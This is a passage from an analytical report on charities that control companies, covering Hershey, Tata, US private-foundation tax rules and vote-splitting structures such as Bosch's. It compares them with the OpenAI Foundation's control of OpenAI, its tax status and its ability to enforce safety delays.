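The state's lawyers argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. Levy reports in *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale* that Fisher warned of a "devastating" loss of jobs and tax base. The state agreed that it was desirable for the trust to diversify, but saw no need to do so within days or weeks.

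The judge accepted much of this. He found that the company, the school and the town had a "symbiotic relationship" and that a buyer would probably cut jobs. Since the trust already earned more than the school spent, he considered the sale unnecessary for its foreseeable needs.

Some of what the town stood to lose was not financial. August Memmi, a local official quoted in Florida Trend's *Business Beat*, said that people's parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey and that without the company the community would "lose that identity".

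The legal case for blocking the sale was weaker. The founding deed devotes the trust's income exclusively to the school and gives the trustees full power over investments. It doesn't require them to keep the company or look after the town. Judge Pellegrini, dissenting in the appeal, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, objected that the attorney general was acting like an extra trustee. Pellegrini thought the state should have waited for an actual agreement, because nobody could know what harm a sale would do before seeing its terms. Wrigley's promise to keep the factories open supports that point, although a buyer might not keep such a promise for long.

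The majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002) considered only whether the judge had apparently reasonable grounds for a temporary order.

Opponents of the sale also argued that Milton Hershey wanted the trust to benefit the area, because the deed gives local orphans priority for places at the school. But according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, he had considered selling the company himself more than once and always meant his wealth to go first to the orphans.

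Even someone who puts the town first should have doubts about blocking the sale. Klick and Sitkoff point out that the trust could have sold the company, given its entire gain to the community and still ended up with a safer portfolio. Keeping control didn't secure the jobs either. In 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, cut 1,500 jobs and open a factory in Mexico.

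### Later offers

The trust became a more demanding owner later that year. Its chairman complained that the share price had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002, and the trust replaced several of the company's directors. It also promised to keep control, which ended informal merger talks with Cadbury. The chairman paid close attention to the share price even though he was committed to local ownership and had been one of the lawyers advising opponents of the 2002 sale.

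Hershey tried to buy Cadbury in 2010, but Kraft outbid it and later spun off much of the business into a new company, Mondelez, according to Econlib. In 2016 Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey. Hershey's board refused, and Mondelez gave up that August.

The attorney general's office had separately been looking into the trustees' pay and conduct. A settlement that July required long-serving trustees to leave and limited trustees' pay and terms of service. This was more ordinary supervision than the 2002 lawsuit, because it concerned how the trustees treated the charity rather than what the charity owned.

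Mondelez tried again to buy Hershey in December 2024, and the trust reportedly turned it down because the price was too low. That reason suggests the trust wasn't determined to keep control at any price. It still controlled Hershey in the summer of 2026.

### Selling control of OpenAI

The Hershey trustees moved toward giving up control because the trust depended financially on the company, but local politics and a disputed view of the founder's wishes led them to keep it. The OpenAI Foundation could face the same financial temptation. If a buyer would pay 25% extra for control, a $300 billion stake would bring in another $75 billion. A director who thought mainly about grants could argue, as Klick and Sitkoff do about Hershey, that refusing to sell means giving up money the charity could have had.

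The argument is weaker at OpenAI because the Foundation's control serves its charitable purpose. The Hershey school can teach children no matter who controls the chocolate company. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to make sure that AI benefits humanity, which would be much harder if someone else chose OpenAI's directors.

State officials also have different reasons to act. Hershey's workers knew a sale could hurt them, lived in Pennsylvania and could vote for governor. The people a safety delay protects live all over the world, and most would never know it had helped them. Concern for local jobs could even lead officials to favor speed at OpenAI. When California's attorney general let the recapitalization go ahead, the announced commitments included keeping the company in the state.

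An attorney general who wanted to enforce a safety delay could take some encouragement from the Hershey case. Fisher won an injunction just over three weeks after first going to court, even though the injunction threatened to cost the charity hundreds of millions of dollars. The judge gave that potential loss little weight because the school already had more income than it spent. The OpenAI Foundation would have trouble persuading a court that it needed the money more than the school did, since it plans to give away only about a third of 1% of its wealth this year.

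## What do the disputes over dividends and listing at Tata show?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey Trust control publicly traded companies. The charities that control Tata, India's largest business group, own shares with no market price, and their chairman has opposed listing them. The charities rely on dividends, which the OpenAI Foundation doesn't receive.

### From TCS to the Trusts

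Tata Trusts is a group of 13 charities. Seven of them own 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company for 31 businesses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Why Tata Sons Is Under Pressure To List As Trust Divisions Emerge*. Two of the seven, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, together hold more than half of Tata Sons. The largest minority owner is the Shapoorji Pallonji (SP) Group, the Mistry family's indebted construction business, with 18.4%.

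Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT company, supplied 87% of Tata Sons' dividend income in the year to March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *TCS payout to Tata Sons drops 12% in FY26*. Tata Sons owns 71.77% of TCS, which paid out about 94% of its free cash flow in the year to March 2025, according to Mint.

The table below uses figures from Outlook Business' *Tata Sons standalone profit rises 21.8% to ₹31,961 cr in FY26*. The last two rows show the dividend per share multiplied by 404,146, the number of shares given in Outlook Business' *Tata Sons Profit Jumps Nearly 10-fold in Last Half-Decade*.

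| Billion rupees | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends from TCS to Tata Sons | 321.8 | 282.9 |
| All dividends received by Tata Sons | 361.5 | 325.3 |
| Tata Sons' net profit | 262.3 | 319.6 |
| Tata Sons' dividend to its shareholders | 26.2 | 44.7 (proposed) |
| The Trusts' 66% of that dividend | 17.3 | 29.5 |

TCS paid 12% less in the second year, but Tata Sons' board proposed raising its own dividend by 71%, which would give the Trusts about $310 million. It could do this because it pays out so little of its profit, 10% in the first year and 14% in the second. The Trusts' income therefore depends less on how TCS does in any one year than on how much Tata Sons decides to keep.

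Tata Sons has other uses for the money. Three of its newer businesses, Air India, Tata Digital and Tata Electronics, lost a combined 288 billion rupees in the year to March 2026, slightly more than TCS paid in dividends. A charity that cared only about this year's grants would want Tata Sons to invest less and pay out more. The low payout suggests the Trusts have not pushed very hard for this, even though they are the majority owner.

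### The removal of Cyrus Mistry

Cyrus Mistry, whose family owns the SP Group, became chairman of Tata Sons in 2012, and the board removed him in October 2016. In November, Tata Sons complained that dividends from its companies other than TCS had shrunk while he was in charge. This fits the idea that an owner that depends on dividends will punish a chairman who lets them fall, but it was only one of many complaints, and TCS paid far more in dividends than all the other companies combined.

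Mistry's supporters blamed the Trusts for interfering. Ratan Tata, a former chairman of Tata Sons, led the Trusts at the time. *Listing Tata Sons Key to Reforming Governance*, an opinion piece in Moneylife, argues that he and a fellow trustee treated their directors' veto as a right to dictate to the company, and believed they could ask for information on any subject they considered material.

The veto comes from Tata Sons' articles of association, the company's governing rules. Article 104B lets the two main trusts nominate a third of the directors, as long as the Trusts own at least 40% of the company. Under Article 121, a board decision also needs the support of a majority of those nominees, so the Trusts can block a proposal that every other director supports.

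The SP Group fought the removal in court for five years and alleged that the Trusts had abused these articles. In 2021 India's Supreme Court dismissed the allegations and upheld the articles, especially the rights of the Trusts' nominees, according to Outlook Business' *The Tata Power Struggle*. The ruling made the Trusts' position look very secure, but it apparently didn't settle what happens if their nominees disagree with each other.

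### The central bank's rule

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, regulates Tata Sons as a finance company because its main business is holding stakes in other companies. The RBI requires the largest finance companies, which it calls the upper layer, to list on a stock exchange, and Tata Sons had until September 30, 2025 to do so.

Tata Sons instead tried to leave the category by paying off its debts and applying in March 2024 to give up its registration. The deadline passed without a listing or a decision on the application. Jain (2025) reported that the RBI's governor would say only that a company can keep operating until it loses its registration.

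In 2026 the RBI took away Tata Sons' options for avoiding a listing. In April it published rules that count money from group companies as indirect "public funds" if those companies can borrow in the debt markets, according to Business Today's *RBI's NBFC rule poses a hurdle for Tata Sons' plans* (2026). In June it put every finance company with assets of at least 1 trillion rupees (about $10 billion) in the upper layer, and Tata Sons had 1.75 trillion. It rejected Tata Sons' application in September. In November it told the company to follow all the upper-layer rules, including listing, according to Prokerala's *Tata Sons must follow all upper-layer NBFC rules, including listing* (2026).

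The Trusts, however, believed the RBI had only asked Tata Sons to find a lawful way to stay unlisted, according to Business Standard's *RBI told Tata Sons to find lawful course, not to list* (2026). On September 28 they proposed merging two operating companies into Tata Sons so that it would no longer count as a finance company.

After the merger, investments in Tata companies would make up 1.77 trillion of Tata Sons' 2.00 trillion rupees of net assets, or 88.5%. This is just under the 90% mark that the Trusts cited in The New Indian Express' *Tata Trusts propose Tata Sons rejig to retain holding company's private status* (2026). The merger would also need the RBI's consent.

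### Who wants a listing?

The SP Group wants Tata Sons to list because it needs money and can't freely sell its very valuable stake while the company is private. Finshots' *The Tata Trusts saga explained* describes a $3.25 billion bond that the group issued at a yield of 19.75%. Interest at that rate comes to about $640 million a year, while the group's share of Tata Sons' proposed 2026 dividend is only about $86 million.

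Two trustees, Venu Srinivasan and Vijay Singh, also support a listing. They argue that expanding into areas such as semiconductors will take more capital than the group can generate itself. InGovern, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, thinks a listing would raise the value of the listed Tata companies that own stakes in Tata Sons. It also wants independent directors to fill at least half the holding company's board, according to The Tribune's *InGovern urges Tata Group companies to push for Tata Sons listing*.

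The Trusts have less to gain from a listing. Sougata Ray, a professor quoted in ISB's *Tata Sons central bank IPO* (2025), said they have "no compulsion or incentive" to list because they don't need to unlock value or raise capital. Two Tata executives told Sood and John (*Dissent aside, Tata Trusts keen to keep Tata Sons private*, 2025) that a public offering would dilute the Trusts' stake and weaken their influence.

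Indian tax law makes dilution harder to avoid. Under the Income Tax Act of 1961, a charity generally risked its tax exemption by holding company shares, except those already in its endowment on June 1, 1973. A new act replaced that law in April 2026 but appears to keep the restriction. The main trusts received their original Tata Sons shares long before 1973, so they can keep them, but they can't easily buy new ones to maintain their percentage stake. If they sold shares, they would have to put the money into approved investments such as government bonds and bank deposits.

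### The trustees divide

Ratan Tata died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata took over as chairman of the Trusts. The trustees then decided that their nominees on Tata Sons' board would need reappointment every year after turning 75. In September 2025 Noel Tata and Srinivasan proposed keeping Singh, who was 77, on the board, but four other trustees voted against him, according to NDTV's *Tata Trusts Infighting Over Board Seats*. The four tried to nominate one of their own, Mehli Mistry, but Noel Tata and Srinivasan refused.

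The two camps also disagreed about access to information, as Rediff's *Inside The Tata Trusts Showdown* (2025) describes. The dispute was serious enough that Noel Tata and Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, met two senior government ministers that October.

By May 2026 the alliances had changed. Mehli Mistry had left, and Noel Tata and Srinivasan now opposed each other over the listing. Noel Tata did not support Srinivasan's reappointment at one of the smaller trusts, where a new state rule required a unanimous vote (Business Today, *Face off at Tata Trusts expected to last*, 2026). Maharashtra's charity commissioner, who supervises the Trusts, made them postpone a meeting about the listing after Srinivasan and others complained about the Trusts' governance.

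In August, Chandrasekaran said he would not seek another term. He changed his mind after the RBI rejected Tata Sons' application, and on September 17 the board voted four to one to reappoint him. Noel Tata voted against, while Srinivasan, the Trusts' other nominee, voted in favor.

The Trusts called the decision invalid because Article 121 requires a majority of their nominees. "Majority amongst two is two and not one," they said, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Tata Trusts challenges Chandrasekaran's reappointment, says casting vote cannot override AoA* (2026). Tata Sons apparently considers a one-to-one split a tie that the chairman can break.

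Srinivasan says the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust had passed a resolution the day before to stop him from voting on the listing. According to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026), he told the charity commissioner that the resolution interfered with his "independent judgement". Other trustees accused him and Singh of breaching their duties by supporting the listing in public.

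On November 30 the Tata Sons board approved a listing plan, with Chandrasekaran using his casting vote and Noel Tata dissenting. The board rejected the Trusts' merger plan because the merger would limit Tata Sons' ability to fund its businesses, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal* (2026). The directors agreed unanimously to help the SP Group raise cash.

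The listing is still uncertain. The Bombay High Court let the meeting go ahead but made the meeting's resolutions subject to the court's final decision. Prokerala's *Tata Sons board meet* (2026) describes a possible plan to ask shareholders for approval before filing draft documents. The Trusts own two-thirds of the shares, so they may be able to block the listing at that vote if a majority of trustees agree.

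The Trusts' veto looked very strong in 2021, but by 2026 a disagreement between two people had put it in doubt. Srinivasan sits on both boards, and when they disagreed he sided with the company. He may well have been right about the listing, but his choice is still a warning for the OpenAI Foundation, which shares most of its directors with the company, because a charity's power to restrain a company is less useful if the people who must exercise it have already agreed to the company's plans.

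### Living on dividends or on valuation

The Trusts and the OpenAI Foundation both depend on one business, but they are vulnerable to different kinds of bad news. A standard formula shows why. If a company's dividend grows at a steady rate, its share price should be

price = next year's dividend ÷ (*r* − *g*)

where *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the growth rate. If *r* is 8% and *g* is 5%, the share is worth about 33 times next year's dividend. If investors start to expect growth of only 4%, it is worth 25 times, a fall of a quarter.

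| Event | Next year's dividend | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth falls from 5% to 4% | No change | Falls 25% |
| The company skips one dividend, then recovers | Falls 100% | Falls about 3% |

The slower growth would barely reduce the income of a charity living on dividends at first, and even ten years later that income would be only 9% lower than otherwise. A skipped dividend would cost the charity a whole year's income. For a charity that depends on the share price, the slower growth would do more damage than a skipped dividend.

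Suppose each charity's company considers a delay for safety reasons. If the delay wipes out a year's profit but does no lasting damage, the dividend-dependent charity has more reason to object, unless it has savings or the company can pay dividends from reserves. If the delay makes investors think the company is falling behind, the valuation-dependent charity loses more. The OpenAI Foundation therefore has more financial reason to worry about OpenAI's competitive position than about one year of low profit.

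The Trusts and the SP Group own the same kind of Tata Sons shares but disagree about a listing because their needs differ. The Trusts can fund their work from dividends and have resisted a market price for the shares, while the SP Group wants a listing because it needs to turn its shares into cash. The OpenAI Foundation's need for cash from its shares makes it closer to the SP Group, but it is under much less pressure to sell because it has no comparable debts and its grants are still small.

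This comparison is about money. It doesn't show how either charity would treat a danger to the public, because none of the three disputes at Tata was about giving up profit from a harmful product. A steady interest in dividends could make an owner patient, but it could also lead the owner to protect a harmful product that pays reliably.

### What a listing changes

A listing would give the Trusts' stake a daily price. A fall in that price wouldn't by itself change the dividends the Trusts receive, but trustees might find a large fall hard to ignore. OpenAI's planned offering would put the Foundation's directors in a similar position.

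Investors seem to favor a Tata Sons listing. Shares in Tata companies surged after the November vote, according to The National's *Tata Group shares surge as parent Tata Sons board pushes ahead* (2026). Investors may have expected the companies' stakes in Tata Sons to become easier to value, or the Trusts to lose influence. As with the jump in Hershey's share price in 2002, we can't tell from the price alone which explanation is right.

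A listed company also has to disclose more, and sooner. Tata Sons already publishes an annual report that includes its chairman's pay, so this would be a smaller change than it sounds. Listing may make a bigger difference by letting outside investors question the Trusts' role and compare the company's results every quarter.

A listing would bring in many new shareholders who might sue. A large minority owner can already sue at a private company, as the SP Group did, though it lost. New shareholders could object if they thought the Trusts were using the veto to protect their grants at everyone else's expense. At OpenAI, shareholders might object to an expensive delay, but the mission-only clause would give directors a defense if they had acted for safety reasons.

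The Trusts would probably keep their majority. If Tata Sons issued new shares, the Trusts' stake would become

66% × (1 − *x*)

where *x* is the new shares' portion of the enlarged company. An offering of 5% would leave the Trusts with 62.7%. They would fall below half only if the new shares made up more than 24% of the company, and below the 40% needed for their special rights only at about 39%. If the SP Group sold some of its existing shares instead, the Trusts' percentage wouldn't change at all. Their veto is more exposed than their majority, because regulators or new investors may object to it.

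Control of OpenAI is even less sensitive to dilution, because it comes from the Foundation's Class N stock. A listing would not make OpenAI pay dividends either, so the Foundation would still depend on the company's valuation.

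## What limits does US law place on charities that own companies?

US tax law generally limits private foundations to 20% of a company's voting stock, so a US private foundation couldn't hold the 77% of votes that the Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation has in Novo Nordisk. The limit doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of OpenAI's directors, because it is a public charity despite its name. If the limit did apply, it could weaken the Foundation's control of OpenAI far more than its financial dependence on the company.

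### What Congress wanted to stop

Public charities, such as universities and hospitals, usually serve the public directly or raise money from many donors. Private foundations usually get their money from one person, family or company. Congress wrote most of the rules for private foundations in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, after years of complaints that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their businesses.

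A founder could give a company's shares to a foundation, deduct the gift from taxable income, and keep running the company as the foundation's chair. A 1965 Treasury Department report raised several objections to such arrangements. If the company paid little in dividends, taxpayers had subsidized a gift that did almost nothing for charity. A company whose owner paid no tax and didn't press for dividends could also have an unfair advantage over its competitors. And the foundation's directors might spend their time on the business instead of grants.

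In the most famous example, the Ford family gave the Ford Foundation most of the Ford Motor Company's stock as nonvoting shares and kept the voting shares. This let the family avoid a huge estate tax bill and keep control of the company.

### The rules for private foundations

Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code limits "excess business holdings". A private foundation may own

20% − the percentage owned by its insiders

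of a company's voting stock. Insiders, or "disqualified persons", include the foundation's managers, its large donors and their families. If they own 15% of the votes, the foundation can own only 5%. The 20% rises to 35% if the foundation proves that unrelated people effectively control the company. The foundation can also own nonvoting stock if its insiders have no more than 20% of the votes, a condition that rules out the Ford arrangement. A stake of up to 2% of both the votes and the value is always allowed.

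A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift or inheritance has five years to sell the excess. The Treasury can allow five more if the gift was unusually large and complex and the foundation tried to sell but couldn't get close to a fair price. After that, the foundation owes a yearly tax of 10% of the excess stock's value. If it still hasn't sold when the tax authorities demand payment, it owes another 200% of that value.

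Section 4944 taxes investments that jeopardize a foundation's charitable purpose. An investment passes if the foundation's managers used ordinary care and prudence when they made it, even if it later loses money. The regulations call for close scrutiny of some kinds of investment, including the purchase of warrants. But shares that a donor gives to a foundation are generally exempt, so the section does little to stop a foundation from keeping donated stock in its founder's company.

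Section 4942 requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Grants and reasonable administrative costs both count. The foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. It owes a 30% tax on any shortfall, and a 100% tax on any part it still doesn't pay.

These rules don't require a private foundation to diversify its investments. The Lilly Endowment keeps most of its wealth in the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which is legal because it owns only about a tenth of the company.

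### The exception for Newman's Own

When the actor Paul Newman died in 2008, he left his food company, Newman's Own, to his foundation. The company already gave away its profits, but section 4943 required the foundation to sell most of it within ten years. Congress created an exception in February 2018, shortly before the deadline.

To use the exception, a foundation must own all of the company's voting stock and must not have bought it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the company must pay its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of the year, though it can first set aside reasonable reserves. Large donors and their families can't work for the company or borrow from it. Most of the foundation's directors must be people who aren't directors or officers of the company.

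These conditions address the complaints of the 1960s. The profits go to charity, the founder's family can't run the business, and most of the people overseeing the company don't also manage it.

### How the OpenAI Foundation stays a public charity

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows how the nonprofit qualifies. It uses a test of where a charity's money came from over the past five years:

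public support ÷ total support

A charity passes the public support test if public support is at least a third of its total support. Total support is donations plus investment income, such as interest and dividends. Public support includes only donations, and each donor's gifts count only up to 2% of total support. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full. A charity with as little as 10% public support may also pass if other facts, such as its fundraising efforts, show that it depends on the public.

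From 2020 to 2024, the OpenAI nonprofit reported $7.7 million in donations and $1.2 million in investment income, so its public support was 86.75%. It excluded no donations under the 2% cap, which limited the amount that counted as public support to about $177,000 per donor. The donations must therefore have come from at least 44 donors or from sources that count in full, such as other charities.

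This calculation excludes the value of the Foundation's shares and any gains from selling them. A charity can own $167 billion of stock and have very little "support" if the stock pays no dividends. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization.

Keeping that status may be harder in a few years, because nearly all the donations came in 2020 and 2023 and will drop out of the five-year window. The next table shows what would happen without any donations or investment income after 2024.

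| Five-year period | Donations | Investment income | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | $7.69 million | $1.18 million | 86.75% |
| 2023–2027 | $5.03 million | $1.03 million | 83% |
| 2024–2028 | $4,433 | $0.69 million | 0.6% |

A charity that fails the test two years in a row becomes a private foundation from the start of the second year, which on these figures would be January 2029. This could happen sooner if the Foundation keeps a lot of cash in the bank. About $9 million of interest between 2025 and 2027 would push the 2023–2027 result below a third, and $225 million earning 4% produces that much in a year.

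The outcome also depends on where the Foundation gets the cash for its grants, which is unclear. If it sells shares, the gains don't count as support. If the company gave it $1 billion in cash during 2026, total support would rise by that amount, but the 2% cap would limit the increase in public support to about $20 million. Public support for 2022–2026 would then be about 2.5% of total support, far below either threshold.

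Dividends would cause a similar problem. If OpenAI paid a 1% dividend on a $300 billion stake, the Foundation would receive $3 billion a year. It would then need $1.5 billion a year in qualifying donations to keep them at a third of its total support. Dividends would make its grants less dependent on the share price, as they do at Tata, but they could also cause the Foundation to lose its tax status.

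The Foundation has ways to avoid losing its public charity status. A large gift from another public charity would count in full. Individual donors could also help, but because of the 2% cap, at least 17 would be needed to reach a third. The Foundation might also qualify as a different kind of public charity. Schools qualify however few donors they have, which is presumably how the Hershey Trust has kept control of its company. Losing the status is a real possibility, but the Foundation can anticipate it and has good lawyers.

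### What if it were a private foundation?

The tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. In an example from the US tax agency (IRS, 2010), a foundation owns 20% of a class of stock that elects three of a company's eight directors, so it has 20% × 3/8, or 7.5%, of the voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation owns all of the Class N stock, which elects every director, so it has 100% of the voting stock. Other shareholders' power to help remove directors probably wouldn't change that.

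The Foundation would have to give up at least 80% of its voting power. But it could apparently keep all of its ordinary shares, because they don't elect directors, so they count as nonvoting stock. A private foundation can own any amount of nonvoting stock if its insiders have no more than 20% of the votes. The Foundation's insiders have no votes as long as the Foundation owns all the Class N stock.

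The warrant wouldn't violate section 4943 either, because the regulations don't count warrants as ownership of stock. The shares would count only once the Foundation received them.

On this reading, the law would take away most of the Foundation's power to choose OpenAI's directors but would not change its financial interest in OpenAI's growth. The Safety and Security Committee might keep its right to halt a release, since Not For Private Gain describes the committee's rights as contractual.

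The result depends on what happens to the Class N stock. The next table uses the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, assumes the Foundation has between 22.3% and 25.8% of the ordinary shares, and leaves out any shares owned by the Foundation's insiders.

| What happens to the Class N stock | Ordinary shares the Foundation must sell |
|---|---|
| The Foundation keeps a fifth of it and unrelated people get the rest | None |
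| Unrelated people get all of it | None |
| OpenAI cancels it and all shareholders elect the directors | $29 billion to $73 billion |
| The same, and the Foundation proves that outsiders control OpenAI | None |

If all shareholders elected the directors, the Foundation would have to sell another $12.5 billion of stock for every percentage point that insiders owned. Proving outside control could be difficult. According to an IRS training text, a foundation can prove it by showing that a particular unrelated party, or a cohesive group of them, is in control. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, but it owns only about 27% of the shares.

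It is unclear how long the Foundation would have. The five-year period begins when a foundation's holdings change other than by purchase, but here the Foundation's tax status would have changed, not its holdings. If it became a private foundation in January 2029 and got five years, the deadline would be the start of 2034. The extra five years might not be available, because they apply to gifts and bequests, and the Foundation got its shares in exchange for an older claim.

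The tax would also be hard to calculate because nobody knows what the Class N stock is worth. At the $75 billion used in the earlier Hershey comparison, the excess would be $60 billion. The Foundation would then owe $6 billion a year, and eventually another $120 billion.

The Newman's Own exception wouldn't help. The Foundation might meet the requirement to own all the voting stock, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, which the exception doesn't allow. Once OpenAI made a profit, it would also have to send all of it to the Foundation, and its other shareholders would be very unlikely to agree.

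#### The payout

A 5% payout on a $300 billion stake is $15 billion a year, or 15 times what the Foundation plans to give in 2026. If it gave only $1 billion, it would owe $4.2 billion in tax on the shortfall.

OpenAI pays no dividends, so the Foundation would probably have to sell shares to meet the payout rule. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would still own about 60% of its original stake after ten years. The payout rule would therefore gradually reduce the Foundation's dependence on OpenAI, while the limit on voting stock might not reduce it at all.

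But as long as the Foundation still owned most of its shares, the payout rule could make its directors more sensitive to the share price. If the price halved, the required grants would fall from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, and some organizations expecting money would not get it.

#### A possible way out

The Foundation could argue that these limits don't apply because OpenAI's business is charitable. Section 4943 doesn't cover a "functionally related" business, meaning one whose activities substantially advance the foundation's purpose. Such a business would probably be exempt from the 5% payout calculation too.

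In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit listed the company's work, including the video model Sora and free access to the model o1-mini, among its own charitable accomplishments. ProMarket notes that OpenAI once told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require the business to be related to the charity's purpose "aside from the need of the foundation for income", so Taylor's point that a more successful OpenAI can fund more philanthropy is irrelevant to this test. OpenAI would have to show that selling its products helps AI benefit humanity. That is plausible for safety research and medical tools, but harder to show for an ordinary office subscription.

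### The duties that already apply

Public charities don't have to follow the three rules above, but the law still requires their directors to act with reasonable care and put the charity's purpose ahead of their own interests.

Nearly every state, including Delaware and California, has also adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a model law on charitable funds. The act requires a charity to diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of "special circumstances", it would serve its purposes better without diversifying. The charity must also decide within a reasonable time of receiving property whether to keep it.

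The Foundation has a strong case for keeping its Class N stock, because the stock lets it choose OpenAI's directors, which is part of its mission. The model law doesn't treat an asset as an investment if a charity holds it mainly to accomplish its purpose. This argument is harder to make for the ordinary shares, because the Foundation's control doesn't depend on them.

The Foundation has other reasons to keep its shares for now. They have no public market, so a hurried sale might bring a low price, and a large sale could alarm the investors OpenAI needs. These are good reasons to sell slowly, but they will be weaker reasons to keep the whole stake once the shares trade daily. Expecting the price to keep rising is an even weaker reason, since diversifying is meant to protect the charity if it doesn't.

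The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge a failure to diversify, but members of the public generally can't. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify "in case the AI bubble bursts", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy put it in January 2026. But both attorneys general let the recapitalization go ahead knowing that nearly all the nonprofit's wealth would be in OpenAI, so they would find it awkward to sue over that soon afterward. A stock market listing would give them a reason to reconsider.

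The two states negotiated some protection against conflicts of interest. The company must have a conflict policy and a majority of independent directors, but its board decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence.

Enforcement also takes money and staff. Before the recapitalization, Aprill and Chan Loui warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the "depleted budgets" of state and federal regulators would make it hard to protect the charity's interests. Critics of the planned listing say in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI would be the first 501(c)(3) charity (the standard tax-exempt kind) to take a company it controls public. If so, regulators would have few precedents to follow.

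### Are the 1969 rules good policy?

The strongest argument for the rules is that without them, money can sit in a foundation and never reach charitable causes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no minimum payout, awarded grants worth about 1.6% of its wealth in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to give a much smaller share this year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a large California grantmaker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount". Taxpayers support charities through forgone tax revenue, so it is reasonable to expect charities to spend something in return.

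California successfully separated foundations from companies in the 1990s. When nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies, the state required them to preserve their charitable assets. The deals created foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the insurers'. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation considers this independence a core principle that OpenAI's restructuring abandoned. But those foundations weren't responsible for anything like overseeing the release of dangerous AI models, so they lost less by giving up control.

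The case for the limit on voting stock is weaker. It would prohibit most European enterprise foundations, even though their companies have a generally good record. The limit is based on the assumption that charitable control of a business mainly benefits the founder's family, but at OpenAI that control is supposed to let the foundation put safety ahead of profit.

For the OpenAI Foundation, a 5% payout requirement and the Newman's Own rule on separate boards would be much more useful than a limit on votes, but neither would be enough alone. A foundation could meet the payout requirement every year and never stop an unsafe release. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity said the Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

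Congress has recently paid more attention to taxing foundations and their donors than to foundations' control of companies. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on the investment income of the largest private foundations from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped the increase. The increase wouldn't have affected the OpenAI Foundation, because the tax doesn't apply to public charities like it. The U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess business holdings* still contained the 20% limit in August 2026.

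The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to give large amounts of stock to charity after their companies go public, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. Some members of Congress are now worried about these gifts. The founders can deduct the stock's full market value and never pay tax on the gain. A 1% stake in OpenAI would be worth $12.5 billion at the November valuation. If a founder gave that stake to a private foundation, Section 4943 wouldn't require the foundation to sell any of it, because the stake would be below 2%. OpenAI's share price could therefore soon matter to several more charities.

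## Can voting control be separated from the money?

If the 20% limit in US tax law applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would take away most of the Foundation's votes without reducing its financial interest in OpenAI. A separation designed for safety would instead give the votes to people who gain nothing when the company does well, and the profits to a charity with no say in how the company earns them. The people voting would then have no endowment to protect and no grants to fund by pushing for an early release.

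Several companies work roughly this way, including one of OpenAI's closest rivals, Anthropic.

### How lawyers split votes from profits

The basic way to separate voting control from the money is to issue two classes of stock, one with votes but little or no claim on profits, and another with a claim on profits but no votes. Novo Nordisk's ten-vote shares separate the two only partly, since they also carry a normal claim on profits.

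A trust can then hold the voting stock. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust serves a stated aim, such as keeping a company faithful to its mission. It has no beneficiaries, so its founder has to name someone else who can enforce it.

A golden share gives its holder a veto over a few decisions, such as a sale, but not the power to choose directors. The British government kept one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce when it privatized the company in 1987. OpenAI's Class N stock carries similar vetoes and also the power to appoint every director.

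| Company | Who has the votes | Who has the money | Who chooses the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | A partnership, about 93% | A charity, about 94% | The partners |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust, 100% | A nonprofit, 98% | The founder's family |
| Carlsberg | A foundation, about three-quarters | The same foundation, about 30%, and other investors | Denmark's royal academy of sciences |
| Anthropic | A purpose trust for four of seven directors, the founders for three | Founders, employees and investors | The trustees |
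| OpenAI | The Foundation, for all directors | The same Foundation, about a quarter, and other investors | The Foundation's directors |

### Bosch, Patagonia and Carlsberg

Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and power tools, has separated votes from money since 1964. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns nearly all the capital but has no votes. Nearly all the votes belong to a partnership called the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, whose partners are a small group of Bosch insiders and outside business people.

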